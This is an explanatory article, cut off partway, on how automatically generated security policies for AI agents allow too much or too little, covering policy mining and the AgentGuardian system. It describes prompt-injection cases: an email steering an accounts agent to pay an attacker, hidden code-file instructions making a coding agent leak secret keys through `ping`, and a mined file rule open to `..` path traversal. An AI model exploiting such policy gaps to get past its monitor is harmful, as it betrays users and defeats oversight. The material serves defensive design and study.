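# Automatically generated security policies for AI agents and how they fail

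## What is an automatically generated agent policy, and how can it be wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly requesting a tool call and reading the result until it finishes. A security policy for an agent is a set of rules that determines which of those calls are allowed. Administrators have written such rules by hand for decades for firewalls, operating systems and phone apps. Agents have too many tools and take on too many tasks for this to be practical, so developers now use programs to write the policies, often with a language model doing the drafting. A policy generated this way can mistakenly allow calls that its owner never wanted or block calls that the owner did want.

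### Tool calls and the program that checks them

A tool call is a request to run a named function with given arguments. For example, `send_money("Hartley Printing", 480)` would pay a print shop $480. The model only writes the request; ordinary software around it runs the function and returns the result.

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard (Anthropic, *What is Model Context Protocol?*). An MCP server is a program that offers tools. When it receives a `tools/list` request, it returns each tool's name, description and expected arguments. When it receives a `tools/call` request with a tool's name and arguments, it runs that tool. The specification of these messages, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows the list of tools to change over time.

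An agent also reads emails, web pages and documents that strangers wrote. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in such content to make the agent act for them. For example, an email about an invoice might include a line telling the assistant to pay into a new account. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traces the weakness to the technology, which does not inherently separate instructions from data. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning roughly a program with legitimate powers that can be tricked into using them for an outsider.

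If the model can be fooled, the check has to happen outside it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, treats the model as an untrusted component and leaves the decision to a reference monitor, a program that checks every tool call against the policy before the call runs. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, set out three requirements for such a monitor: nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

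A monitor that meets all three still enforces only the policy it has. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a policy language for agents, states that the monitor cannot enforce a rule that the policy's owner intended but the policy lacks.

### Allow rules, forbid rules and two conventions

An allow rule names a tool, usually with conditions on its arguments, and permits matching calls. A forbid rule has the same form but blocks matching calls. Two conventions cover the remaining cases: default deny blocks calls that match no rule, and deny-overrides blocks calls that match both an allow rule and a forbid rule.

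Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses both conventions. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe forbid rules as guardrails that apply no matter what the other rules permit. Regardless of the order of the rules, Cedar denies a request if any forbid rule matches it. Otherwise, Cedar allows the request if at least one allow rule matches and denies it if none do.

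The case for default deny goes back at least to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They argued that a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to wrongly refuse it, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists what to exclude tends to wrongly allow access, which "may go unnoticed in normal use". This is a good argument about forgotten rules, but default deny doesn't help when an allow rule is too broad, and that causes much of the trouble with generated policies.

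### Why one fixed policy does not suit a general assistant

A phone app mostly does one job, so its developer can choose the permissions for that job and show them to the user at installation. An analyst can then read the app's code to check whether it needs them. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent has no fixed purpose set by a developer and no fixed program to read. It acts on requests in ordinary language, and each new request may need different permissions. Their example is an agent that works in a browser on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs write access to the comment box to comment on issue 745, but not to summarise it.

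A call to `send_money` is right if the user asked the agent to refund a customer, but it is theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. The arguments may be the same in both cases, so a rule that looks only at the call can't tell them apart. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, conclude that rules written in advance will restrict too much in some contexts and allow too much in others.

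Writing a new policy by hand for every request would take longer than many of the requests, which is the reason to generate them. There are three main ways:

- Policy mining derives rules from records of what a system or an agent has done.
- Policy translation derives them from rules in ordinary language, such as a company's refund terms; AWS has offered translation from English into Cedar as a general product since March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).
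- Per-task generation has a language model write a policy from one user request, and the monitor enforces it only while the agent carries out that request.

In each case, the generator bases the policy on past behaviour, a document, or a sentence or two of instructions. Even if the policy is enforced deterministically, it can be wrong because these sources may poorly reflect what the owner wants.

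### The permit set and the intended set

The permit set of a policy P, written A(P), is the set of calls that the policy allows. Under the two conventions above, these are the calls that match at least one allow rule and no forbid rule. The intended set, I, is the set of calls that the policy's owner, who may be a user, an administrator or an application developer, would want allowed. Over-permission is A(P) minus I, the calls that the policy allows but the owner did not intend. Over-restriction is I minus A(P), the calls that the owner intended but the policy blocks.

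*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case of over-permission in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it could run `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds, without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out in the address lookup that `ping` performs.

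A policy can be wrong by being too restrictive. The AWS documentation page *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds "are limited to $500 or less", but the Cedar rule beneath it tests for `amount < 500`. The monitor would refuse a refund of exactly $500, which the stated requirement allows. The correct operator, `<=`, differs by one character, and the mistake is easy to miss.

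The definitions also imply that a fixed policy can be right for every task only if all the tasks have the same intended set, as is roughly true of a single-purpose app. Otherwise, more careful drafting cannot remove all the errors. The permit set of a fixed policy, A(P), is the same for every task, while the intended set, I(t), depends on the task t. To avoid over-restriction on every task, A(P) must contain the union of all the sets I(t), which lets the agent make any payment that some refund might require, even while it is summarising the inbox. To avoid over-permission on every task, A(P) must fit inside the intersection of all the sets I(t), which may hold little more than reading mail for an assistant that handles both refunds and summaries. A fixed policy that does neither makes both kinds of error, though not necessarily on the same task.

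### A worked example

Take an accounts assistant with five tools: `read_invoice`, `lookup_vendor`, `send_money`, `send_email` and `update_vendor`. The last of these changes a supplier's details in the company's records. A user writes: "Pay invoice 1042 from Hartley Printing, then confirm to them and to Priya in accounts." The invoice is for $480. A generator produces this policy:

1. Allow `read_invoice`.
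2. Allow `lookup_vendor`.
3. Allow `send_money` if the amount is at most $1,000.
4. Allow `send_email` if the recipient is a contact in the vendor records.
5. Forbid `send_email` if the recipient is outside the company.

All five rules look reasonable. Here are ten calls the assistant might make, some because an attacker has planted instructions in an email.

| | Call | Intended? | Policy | Error |
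| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read invoice 1042 | Yes | Allows | |
| 2 | Read invoice 1043, from another supplier | No | Allows | Over-permission |
| 3 | Look up Hartley Printing | Yes | Allows | |
| 4 | Send $480 to Hartley's account on record | Yes | Allows | |
| 5 | Send $480 to an account named in an email | No | Allows | Over-permission |
| 6 | Send $4,800 to Hartley's account on record | No | Blocks | |
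| 7 | Email a confirmation to Hartley's contact | Yes | Blocks | Over-restriction |
| 8 | Email a confirmation to Priya | Yes | Blocks | Over-restriction |
| 9 | Email the invoice to a stranger | No | Blocks | |
| 10 | Change Hartley's account in the records | No | Blocks | |

Among these ten, A(P) is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and I is {1, 3, 4, 7, 8}. Over-permission is therefore {2, 5} and over-restriction is {7, 8}. A(P) and I each have five members, so a reviewer who checked only how much the policy allows would find nothing wrong.

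Each of the four errors has a different cause. Rule 1 allows a tool with any argument, so it permits call 2. Rule 3 checks the amount but not the recipient, so it permits call 5. Call 7 matches both rule 4, which allows it, and rule 5, which denies it, and under deny-overrides the denial takes precedence. Call 8 matches no rule because the policy omits one allowing mail inside the company, so default deny blocks it.

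A count like this treats all errors as equally serious. Reading the wrong invoice is a small lapse, while call 5 sends $480 to a thief. The errors also differ in how people notice them, much as Saltzer and Schroeder would predict. Priya will ask where her confirmation is, but nobody will notice the error in call 5 until somebody tries the call.

A better payment rule would tie the recipient to the company's own records. *Trident* (2026) describes a monitor that takes the permitted account from a trusted vendor record, so an account number copied from an email fails the check. Its rule also expires after one successful payment. The table can't represent this limit because it judges every call alone. Paying Hartley $480 is intended only once, so where history matters, the members of A(P) and I have to be calls together with what came before them. The better rule still depends on a trusted source.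 As *Agenra* notes, a compromised directory can return the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule, which is why call 10 would be so damaging if it went through.

Unlike a set of ten calls, a real permit set is too large to list in a table, because `send_money` alone accepts any recipient and a huge range of amounts. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula true, can compare two permit sets without listing them. It either finds a call that one policy allows and the other blocks, or proves that there is none. But it needs both policies in formal terms, and the owner usually hasn't written down the intended set I.

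### How the two sets drift apart unnoticed

Rule 4 in the example is also shadowed if every supplier's contact is outside the company. It never takes effect, because rule 5 blocks every call it matches, yet someone reading the policy could reasonably believe that the assistant can write to suppliers. The two rules also conflict, since one allows the same calls that the other forbids. Deny-overrides always blocks these calls, but it can't determine which rule the owner meant to apply. In systems that apply the first matching rule instead, as many firewalls do, an early allow rule can disable a later forbid rule. The error is then over-permission, and no failed email alerts the owner to it.

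Tool drift is a change in a tool after someone has written a policy for it. It changes the permit set even though the policy stays the same. Suppose the payment tool gains an optional `currency` argument. Rule 3 still compares the amount with 1,000, so the assistant can now send 1,000 Kuwaiti dinars, which is more than $3,000.

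## Why do policies mined from system logs allow too much?

Administrators were mining policies from logs long before AI agents existed, so most of the evidence on mined policies comes from operating systems, company databases and cloud accounts. A policy has to allow or deny calls that aren't in the log, so a mining program has to generalise, and it can easily generalise too far. Logs also contain attacks and mistakes, and a program that treats every logged call as legitimate produces a policy that allows them. Mined policies sometimes allow too little, usually when the program generalises cautiously from a short log.

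### How audit2allow turns a denial into a rule

SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux) is an access-control layer in the Linux kernel. It uses type enforcement, which labels every process with a domain and every file, socket or other object with a type. An allow rule names a domain, a type, a class of object and the permissions it grants. For example, `allow app app_data_file:file {open read}` lets every process in the `app` domain open and read every file of type `app_data_file`. The kernel blocks any access that no allow rule covers and records the attempt in an audit log. Engineers can also write `neverallow` rules, which stop a policy from compiling if one of its allow rules would permit an access they forbid.

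A new SELinux policy tends to block a lot of legitimate work because its author can't foresee every file a program will touch. Engineers therefore often start in permissive mode, where the kernel logs the accesses the policy would deny but still allows them. The tool `audit2allow` then reads the log and writes an allow rule for each denial.

Wang, in *Automatic Generation, Refinement and Analysis of Security Policies*, a 2016 dissertation on Android's version of SELinux, gives a sample denial. A contacts app in the domain `untrusted_app` tried to write to the file `/data/data/contacts_app/contacts.db`, which has the type `app_data_file`. From this entry `audit2allow` would produce:

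`allow untrusted_app app_data_file:file write;`

The rule lets every process in the `untrusted_app` domain write to every file of that type, not just the contacts app to its own database. If a phone has 50 such apps with 20 such files each, the log entry covers one pair of app and file, while the rule covers 50,000. Ordinary Linux file permissions still keep the apps apart, but SELinux is meant for cases where an attacker has got past those permissions.

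The entry also doesn't record why the app wrote to the file. The app may have been saving a phone number, a bug may have been corrupting the database, or an attacker may have taken the app over. The labels, the class and the permission are the same in all three cases, so `audit2allow` writes the same rule. Once that rule is in force, misuse of it doesn't appear in the audit log, because the kernel logs only denials by default.

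Default labels make the problem worse. Wang describes several Android system programs that needed to read time-zone data in `/data/misc/zoneinfo`. Those files had the label `system_data_file`, the default for everything under `/data`. A rule made from the logged labels would have opened all of `/data` to programs that needed only the time-zone data.

### EASEAndroid: separating attacks from ordinary use

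An engineer is supposed to look at each denial and decide whether it was legitimate. *EASEAndroid* (Wang, Enck and colleagues, 2015) tried to automate that decision, using 1.3 million audit logs collected from Samsung devices over 2014. The logs contained over 14 million denied accesses, which fell into 3,530 distinct access patterns, each consisting of a program, an object, their labels and the permission requested. EASEAndroid started with the phones' existing policy of 5,094 allow rules and 59 `neverallow` rules, and with 17 malicious patterns from nine known exploit kits.

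It then classified new patterns as benign or malicious using three kinds of evidence:

- **Neighbours.** If most of the programs that share a new pattern are already known to be malicious, the pattern probably is too.
- **Distance to existing rules.** A request to append to a file is close to a rule that allows writing to it, so it is probably benign.
- **Timing.** A pattern that keeps turning up within ten minutes of known attack steps is probably part of the attack.

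With strict thresholds, EASEAndroid accepts a classification from any one of these. With looser thresholds, two must agree, the third must not contradict them, and an analyst should check the result. Each round of classifications feeds into the next. Finally, a generator groups similar files by their paths and gives them new labels. It gave the time-zone files their own label, `zoneinfo_file`, and created a rule that covers only the nine patterns in the log.

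By the end of the year, EASEAndroid had correctly classified 336 patterns as benign and 2,182 as malicious. It turned these into 51 allow rules and 280 `neverallow` rules. It misclassified 106 patterns, including 34 malicious ones it labeled benign, and left 906 unclassified. The vendor's analysts later wrote a new policy by hand that permits everything the 51 allow rules permit. Wang used the same handwritten policy to decide which patterns counted as benign, so this agreement is weaker evidence that the allow rules are correct.

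Had an engineer run `audit2allow` over the whole log, 2,182 of the 3,530 patterns it converted, or about 62%, would have been malicious, apart from any that a `neverallow` rule caught. "Malicious" is a somewhat loose category here, since it includes tools for cheating in games that some owners install on purpose. But it also includes apps that had moved themselves out of `untrusted_app` into privileged domains. The labels on such an app make it look like a trusted part of the system.

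EASEAndroid's results depend heavily on its thresholds. At the loosest setting Wang tried, it left only 9% of patterns unclassified, but 41% of those it classified as benign were malicious. At the strictest setting, it classified no malicious patterns as benign but left 38% unclassified. Mistakes also spread from one round to the next, so four patterns wrongly classified as malicious in February had become 72 by December.

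EASEAndroid can't find excess permissions in the existing policy, because a log of denials doesn't record allowed accesses. Wang suggests that analysts mark doubtful rules with `auditallow`, which logs accesses even when the policy allows them, but this only works for rules that somebody already doubts.

### Mining rules about attributes

In attribute-based access control (ABAC), rules refer to properties of users and resources, such as a person's department or a file's type. A rule might let employees read the budgets of projects they work on. Such rules keep working when people join or leave, and they are shorter than a list of each person's permissions. They also generalise by design, since a rule about a department covers people who have never made a request.

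Xu and Stoller (2018), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, present what they believe is the first algorithm for deriving such rules from logs. Besides the log, it needs a table of attributes for every user and resource. It works roughly as follows:

1. Reduce the log to distinct triples of user, resource and operation, and note how often each one occurs.
2. Pick a triple that no rule covers yet. List every relation that holds between its user and its resource, such as "same department".
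3. Build two candidate rules from this triple. One covers all the users in the log who performed the same operation on the same resource and have the same relations to it. The other covers all the operations that this user performed on this resource. Describe people and resources by their attributes, and use names only if the attributes don't single them out.
4. Generalise each candidate by replacing particular values with relations. "Computer science staff may open computer science files" becomes "staff may open their own department's files". Keep the version with the best score.
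5. Go back to step 2 until the rules cover every triple in the log.
6. Merge rules, drop unnecessary conditions, and select the best rules that together still cover the log.

Write L for the set of triples in the log, and A(P) as before for everything that policy P allows. The algorithm tries to make the following quantity small:

Q(P) = size(P) + w_o × |A(P) − L| / (number of users) + w_u × freq(L − A(P))

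The size is a weighted count of the values, operations and relations in the rules. The over-assignments, A(P) − L, are permissions that the policy grants but that are not in the log. The under-assignments, L − A(P), are in the log but denied by the policy, and freq is the share of log entries that they account for. The weights w_o and w_u set the penalty for each kind of mismatch. Denying a few logged triples can be right, because rare entries may be uses of permissions that nobody should have had.

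Individual rules get a score of their own in step 4, and here higher is better:

score(r) = (uncovered log triples that r covers / size of r) × (1 − w′ × share of r's triples that are not in the log)

Both formulas penalise over-assignments without ruling them out. Xu and Stoller explain that a log gives only a lower bound on what people are entitled to do. A policy with no over-assignments would refuse any action that nobody took while the log was running.

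In Xu and Stoller's worked example, the log has three entries: a lecturer adds a score to the gradebook for course CS601, the lecturer reads a score, and a student who is the course's teaching assistant adds a score. At the merging step, the algorithm rejects a combined rule for lecturers and students because it would let the assistant read scores, which doesn't happen in the log. The simplification step then produces a rule that lets anyone who teaches a course add and read scores in its gradebook, so the assistant can read scores after all. (The published pseudocode is stricter at this step than the example, and wouldn't drop a condition if doing so granted a permission absent from the log.) The final rule is correct, since it matches the policy from which Xu and Stoller took the example. But a university that wanted assistants to enter scores without seeing the others could have produced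 the same three log entries.

An over-assignment grants access that doesn't appear in the log. It is over-permission only if the owner didn't intend to allow that access. When the log is incomplete, a correct policy has to include some over-assignments, but the log doesn't show which ones.

Xu and Stoller tested the algorithm by generating artificial logs from four handwritten policies and a set of synthetic ones, then checking how well it recovered each policy. From complete logs, it recovered all four handwritten policies exactly. When the logs contained only 60% of the permissions, the overlap between the mined and original policies was still 0.95 on average, where 1 means identical and copying the log would give 0.6. Less than 3% of what the mined policies allowed was outside the original policy.

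These are good results, but the test conditions were favorable. The logs came from tidy rules written in the same language that the algorithm uses, and the main experiments included no misuse. Xu and Stoller also set the penalty w_o to 50c − 15, where c is the fraction of permissions that the log shows. Someone with a real log doesn't know c, but Xu and Stoller found that a rough estimate is enough. When c was 0.8, guesses between 0.7 and 0.9 changed the overlap by at most 0.04.

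The approach is still in use. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (Kumar, Sundaram and Sural, 2026) uses an improved version of the same algorithm. A language model writes the code that reads the log files and then explains the rules in plain English, but it doesn't generate any rules. Kumar and colleagues describe the log as a record of the "de facto policy", including old settings and manual changes that nobody documented. This is useful for finding out what an organisation does, but if the old settings allowed too much, the mined policy will too.

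### When the log shows only a few of the possible requests

Most people use only a small part of what they are allowed to use. Cotrini Jimenez (2019), in *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, a thesis that presents Rhapsody, an algorithm Cotrini Jimenez published with Thilo Weghorn and David Basin in 2018, deals with such sparse logs. Many miners rate a rule by its confidence:

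confidence(r) = authorised requests in the log that r covers / all possible requests that r covers

The thesis illustrates this problem using an example organisation with 48 people and one permission. The rule "French staff may use it" has a confidence of 0.75, and "engineers may use it" has 0.67, so the French rule ranks higher by confidence. But that figure is an average across all French staff, and it hides that no French technician has ever asked for the permission. There is therefore no evidence for letting French technicians use it.

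Cotrini Jimenez therefore calls a rule overly permissive if adding some condition to it gives a narrower rule that covers at least T requests and has a confidence below K. The administrator sets T and K. With T = 4 and K = 0.3, the French rule is overly permissive because of the four technicians, whose confidence is 0, but the engineers' rule is not. Two older algorithms, APRIORI-SD and APRIORI-C, select the French rule even if the system denied every French technician in the log.

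The thesis compares the algorithms on logs from a large Swiss university and two logs from Amazon. It measures missing privilege by the true positive rate, the share of proper requests that a policy allows, and excess privilege by the false positive rate, the share of improper requests that the policy allows.

| Algorithm | Proper requests allowed | Improper requests allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
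| Xu and Stoller's | Close to 0% | |
| APRIORI-SD and APRIORI-C, as first set | | Above 10% |
| The same two, made stricter | Below 40% | Close to 0% |
| Rhapsody | Above 80% in most cases | Close to 0% |

Xu and Stoller's algorithm, which did so well on 60% of the permissions, denies almost everything it should allow when the log is sparse. This is likely because it penalizes rules that grant permissions not in the log. When the log contains so little, most of the permissions granted by nearly any useful rule are missing from it.

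Cotrini Jimenez also found a fault in the usual way of testing mined policies. Researchers often mine a policy from part of the log and test it on the rest. But the rest contains the same sort of everyday requests. Its few refusals come mostly from human error, and it has hardly any requests that an attacker would make, so a policy that allows far too much does well on the test. The thesis proposes also testing on requests that are absent from the log. In most cases, this led to policies whose F1 score, a combined measure of both kinds of error, was at least 30% better.

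Rhapsody's cautious approach can leave out people who should have access. In the example, the organisation wants secretaries in the United States to have the permission too, but its existing policy wrongly refuses them. The log therefore has no authorised request from any of them, and Rhapsody leaves them out. Cotrini Jimenez defends this much as Saltzer and Schroeder defended default deny, by arguing that people notice a wrong refusal sooner than a wrong grant of access. That seems right for an organisation whose staff will complain when they are wrongly refused, though it depends on how administrators respond to the complaints.

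### Cloud logs, and what counts as excess

*Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) used a much larger real log, which a software company provided from its AWS account. The log covered 16 months and contained 4.7 million events by 38 people. The company's policy at the time allowed everyone to do everything. Sanders and Yue mined a policy from one period of the log, typically 30 days, and scored it against the next period.

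Their algorithm looks for combinations of attributes that often occur together, turns each combination into a candidate rule, and gives it a score:

score(r) = share of the remaining log entries that r covers + ω × (1 − share of all possible requests that r allows without support in the log)

The algorithm adds the best rule to the policy, removes the log entries that the rule covers, and repeats until no entries are left. The weight ω sets the balance between granting too little privilege and granting too much.

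Sanders and Yue measure the same two rates as the thesis on Rhapsody but define them by which privileges people use in the period after the policy is mined. A privilege is missing if somebody tried to use it in that period and the policy would have refused. It is excess if the policy allowed it and nobody used it. Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect method. Their algorithm scored 0.997, against 0.927 for a simple method based on roles. With 30 days of data, it granted more of the privileges people later used than the role-based method did with 120 days.

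A policy with an area of 0.997 can still allow too much because there are so many possible requests. The smaller of the two datasets had 510 million possible combinations of attributes, so a false positive rate of 5% means that the policy allows about 25 million combinations that nobody used. Most of these are probably harmless, but the rate doesn't show which ones aren't.

The definitions also measure a policy against the next month's behaviour rather than the owner's intentions. Permission to restore a backup counts as excess in any month without a disaster. If an employee copies customer records without authorisation in both periods, a policy that allows it is scored as correct. Missing privilege is also weighted by frequency, so refusing one emergency action barely changes the score when there are thousands of routine ones.

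Sanders and Yue excluded events produced by automated processes because these were so regular that good policies were easy to derive. The people were far less predictable, using an average of 168 different actions each over the 16 months, with a standard deviation of 179. How well policies can be mined from an AI agent's own runs depends a lot on whether the agent behaves more like the automated processes or more like the people.

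AWS customers can mine their logs with IAM Access Analyzer, a service for reviewing permissions. It reads up to 90 days of one user's or role's activity from CloudTrail, the same kind of log that Sanders and Yue used, and drafts a policy from the actions it finds. For many actions, the draft contains placeholders that the customer has to replace with the resources the action may be used on. The draft omits `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to another service, because CloudTrail doesn't record it. It also omits individual data operations, such as reading a file from storage, and usually the actions of a job that runs once a year. These omissions make the draft too strict, but a customer who fills them with a wildcard makes it too permissive.

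*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, by D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, presents a method developed largely at AWS that starts instead with a policy the user has already written. It uses the access history to find the least permissive local modification of that policy. The result is more restrictive than the original, so the log can't add a permission that the user's policy lacked. But if the application has been misusing a permission it already had, the misuse is part of the history, and the new policy may well keep that permission.

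### Six log entries and two rules

Suppose that Priya, Tom and Mei are clerks in a firm's accounts department. Each of them has approved payments in the domestic queue and in the overseas queue, which makes six log entries. The department also employs two temporary workers, who have never approved a payment. Other departments have clerks of their own. Two rules fit the log:

- **Narrow:** clerks in accounts may approve payments in the payment queues.
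- **Broad:** anyone in accounts may approve payments in the payment queues.

Both rules allow all six entries. The broad one also lets two temporary workers approve payments in two queues, which is four over-assignments. The narrow rule has size 4 (accounts, clerk, payment queue, approve) and the broad rule has size 3. The table shows Xu and Stoller's Q, where lower is better, with w_o = 35, the value they would use for a complete log.

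| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log entries allowed | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Over-assignments | 0 | 4 |
| Size | 4 | 3 |
| Q in a firm of 20 people | 4 | 3 + 35 × 4/20 = 10 |
| Q in a firm of 200 people | 4 | 3 + 35 × 4/200 = 3.7 |

The narrow rule scores better in the small firm and the broad rule scores better in the large one, even though the accounts department is the same in both. The formula divides the number of over-assignments by the number of users, so hiring 180 people in other departments lowers the penalty for letting two temporary workers approve payments.

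The test for overly permissive rules in Cotrini Jimenez's thesis would reject the broad rule in both firms if T is 4, because the temporary workers account for four possible requests and have made none of them. Under Sanders and Yue's scoring, the broad rule looks better if the temporary workers approve payments next month, whether or not anyone wanted them to.

If a log shows that an employee has never approved a payment, they may have been hired to do so and not got round to it, or the firm may strictly forbid it. The log is the same either way. A policy miner could tell which is true only with information from outside the log, such as a contract, a written rule or a manager.

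### Gold's theorem and how far it applies

The log in this example contains only positive examples, which are calls that somebody was allowed to make. E. Mark Gold proved a limit on learning from such examples in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). In Gold's setting, a language is a set of strings, and a learner receives strings from an unknown language one at a time. They may come in any order and may repeat, but every string in the language eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses the language. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is correct and never changes. It identifies a class of languages if it does this for every language in the class and every possible order of examples.

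The theorem states that if a class contains every finite language and at least one infinite language, no learner can identify the class in the limit from positive examples.

In the proof, the learner first sees one string of the infinite language over and over. It must eventually guess the finite language that contains only this string, because that may be the right answer. A second string is then added, and the two are repeated until the learner guesses the language containing just those two. Then a third is added, and so on. Every string of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner never stops changing its guess, so it fails to identify the infinite language. A learner that avoids this by guessing the infinite language early will be wrong about some finite one, and no further positive example will correct it.

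For policies, a call corresponds to a string and a permit set to a language. Many policy languages can list individual calls and can also express rules that match infinitely many, such as "read any file under `/reports`". If a miner has to choose among all the policies that such a policy language can express, the theorem applies, and no miner can be sure of finding the right one. The learner that jumps early corresponds to a miner that allows too much. Once its policy is too broad, every legitimate call fits it, so more logging never reveals the error.

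However, the theorem doesn't apply to Xu and Stoller's setting, which has a fixed, finite set of users, resources and operations. There, a miner that allowed only what it had seen would reach the correct policy once every intended request had appeared, though with sparse logs that could take a long time. The theorem also requires an exactly correct answer under the worst possible order of examples, whereas an administrator might accept a policy that is nearly right. Finally, the result depends on how many policies are possible. If the owner first narrows the choice to a finite list of candidates, a learner can succeed by always picking one that fits the log and doesn't contain a smaller candidate that also fits.

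Real logs are also worse than Gold's setting, where every example belongs to the language. As the Android logs show, real logs can contain many examples that don't.

Any policy that allows all the calls in a log fits that log, however much else it allows. Examples of calls that should be refused would help. Gold showed that learners can identify far larger classes when they see both positive and negative examples, correctly labelled. Logs contain refusals, but the old policy made those decisions and may have been wrong. In Cotrini Jimenez's example, secretaries look like people who shouldn't have access because of such mistakes. In EASEAndroid's data, 336 of the refused patterns turned out to be legitimate.

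Wang also tried using functional tests, which reflect what the designers wanted more closely than system logs do. Developers write these tests to check that each feature works, so an access that occurs during a test probably serves a purpose. Wang's system, SPOKE, ran 665 tests of a phone maker's device-management features and compared the recorded accesses with 1,356 related policy rules. The tests at least partly supported 1,036 of the rules. Among the other 320, SPOKE found 210 access patterns that were too permissive, and the phone maker's engineers confirmed the findings and revised the policy. A necessary rule can look unjustified if no test covers it, so someone still has to check each rule before removing it.

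## Do policies mined from an agent's own runs have the same faults?

Policies mined from an agent's own runs mostly have the same faults. A record of those runs can include the user's request, the order of the tool calls and every argument, which is more than an SELinux denial contains. Some of this information helps a mining program separate attacks from ordinary work. But the program still has to generalise from the recorded calls, and a log of good runs, like an audit log, doesn't show how far it should.

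### How AgentGuardian builds a policy

Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGuardian*, mine policies from a staging phase, a trial period in which users give the agent valid requests while a monitoring tool records what it does. This resembles the functional tests that Wang used for Android, since people choose the requests to represent proper use. From the recordings, a generator writes a policy for each tool of each agent:

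1. It lists the order of the tool calls in every run and combines the lists into a graph. The graph connects one tool to another only if the second directly followed the first in at least one run.
2. It converts each call into 150 numbers. Of these, 144 represent the agent's written reasoning, the tool, its input and its result, in such a way that similar texts get similar numbers. The other six record token counts, hours of the day and durations. The generator then groups similar calls into clusters.
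3. It looks for beginnings and endings that similar inputs share and drafts regular expressions from them. A regular expression is a template that a piece of text either matches or doesn't. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, merges the drafts into a smaller set that should still match every legitimate input.
4. For numeric attributes, it takes limits from the values it observed, such as the earliest and latest hour or the longest input.

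A call goes through only if the agent reached the tool along a path in the graph and the call satisfies at least one of the cluster rules R₁ to R_K:

allowed = permitted path AND (R₁ OR R₂ OR … OR R_K)

Each rule requires a call's text to match a pattern and its numbers to stay within limits. A call needs to satisfy only one rule, so a single loose rule can allow calls that all the strict ones would reject.

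The graph doesn't help much against an attack that uses the right tools in the right order. In Abaev and colleagues' example, a research agent lists the files in a folder, reads one or more of them and then searches the web. If an attacker gets the agent to read one more file, the order is still correct, so only the conditions on the file's path could block the extra read.

### A rule for reading files

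For the same research agent, the generator produced this pattern for the paths of files it may read:

`\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt`

A path must start with `./`, which means the current folder, and end with `.txt`. The part in between must match one of three alternatives, separated by `|`. The expression `[^\s]*` matches any characters except whitespace.

Abaev and colleagues describe the pattern as limiting access to `.txt` files in the Cars and AI folders, with a further restriction on names in the AI folder. That describes the first two alternatives correctly, but the third accepts any path without spaces:

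| Path | First alternative | Second | Third | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `./Cars/prices.txt` | Matches | | Matches | Allowed |
| `./AI/ai-agents-2025.txt` | | Matches | Matches | Allowed |
| `./AI/draft.txt` | | | Matches | Allowed |
| `./payroll/salaries.txt` | | | Matches | Allowed |
| `./../../home/priya/passwords.txt` | | | Matches | Allowed |
| `./Cars/price list.txt` | | | | Blocked |

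The fifth path uses `..` to climb out of the current folder, so unless the tool or the operating system prevents it, the agent can read text files almost anywhere on the machine. The pattern blocks the last path because of the space, even though the agent is supposed to use that folder. The first two alternatives are redundant because the third matches everything they match, yet the language model was supposed to remove redundant patterns in step 3.

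The language model may have added the third alternative, which matches everything, to cover folders other than Cars and AI. Abaev and colleagues list a legitimate request for a folder called `./Cardiology`, which a rule limited to Cars and AI would have blocked. If the staging runs included folders like this, the rule had to allow them, but it could have done so by listing them.

The same policy also has the opposite fault. It allows the agent to read files only between 07:33:09 and 20:25:33. Abaev and colleagues describe this as normal working hours, but the limits are just the earliest and latest times in the staging data. The rule would block a researcher who starts work at 07:30 until 07:33:09, and it would not block an attack at noon.

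Limits like this reject some legitimate runs even when the work hasn't changed. Suppose the window was set from 60 staging runs, with one time recorded for each, and the next run comes from the same distribution. Its time is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 61, and it falls outside the window if it ranks first or last. The chance of a wrong refusal is therefore 2/61, or about 3%, and every other numeric limit in the policy adds to it.

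### Two missed violations out of twenty

Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on two applications whose agents ran on GPT-4.1. Knowledge Assistant researches a topic and emails a summary, and IT Support diagnoses faults on computers. For each application, they generated 100 benign inputs and used 60 for staging and 40 for testing. They added ten inputs with incorrect values or misleading instructions.

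| | Knowledge Assistant | IT Support | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violations missed | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 20 |
| Benign runs wrongly rejected | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 80 |
| Benign runs spoiled by the agent's own mistakes | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 6 of 80 |

Twenty cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. The policies missed two of the 20 violations, or 10%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 31.7%.

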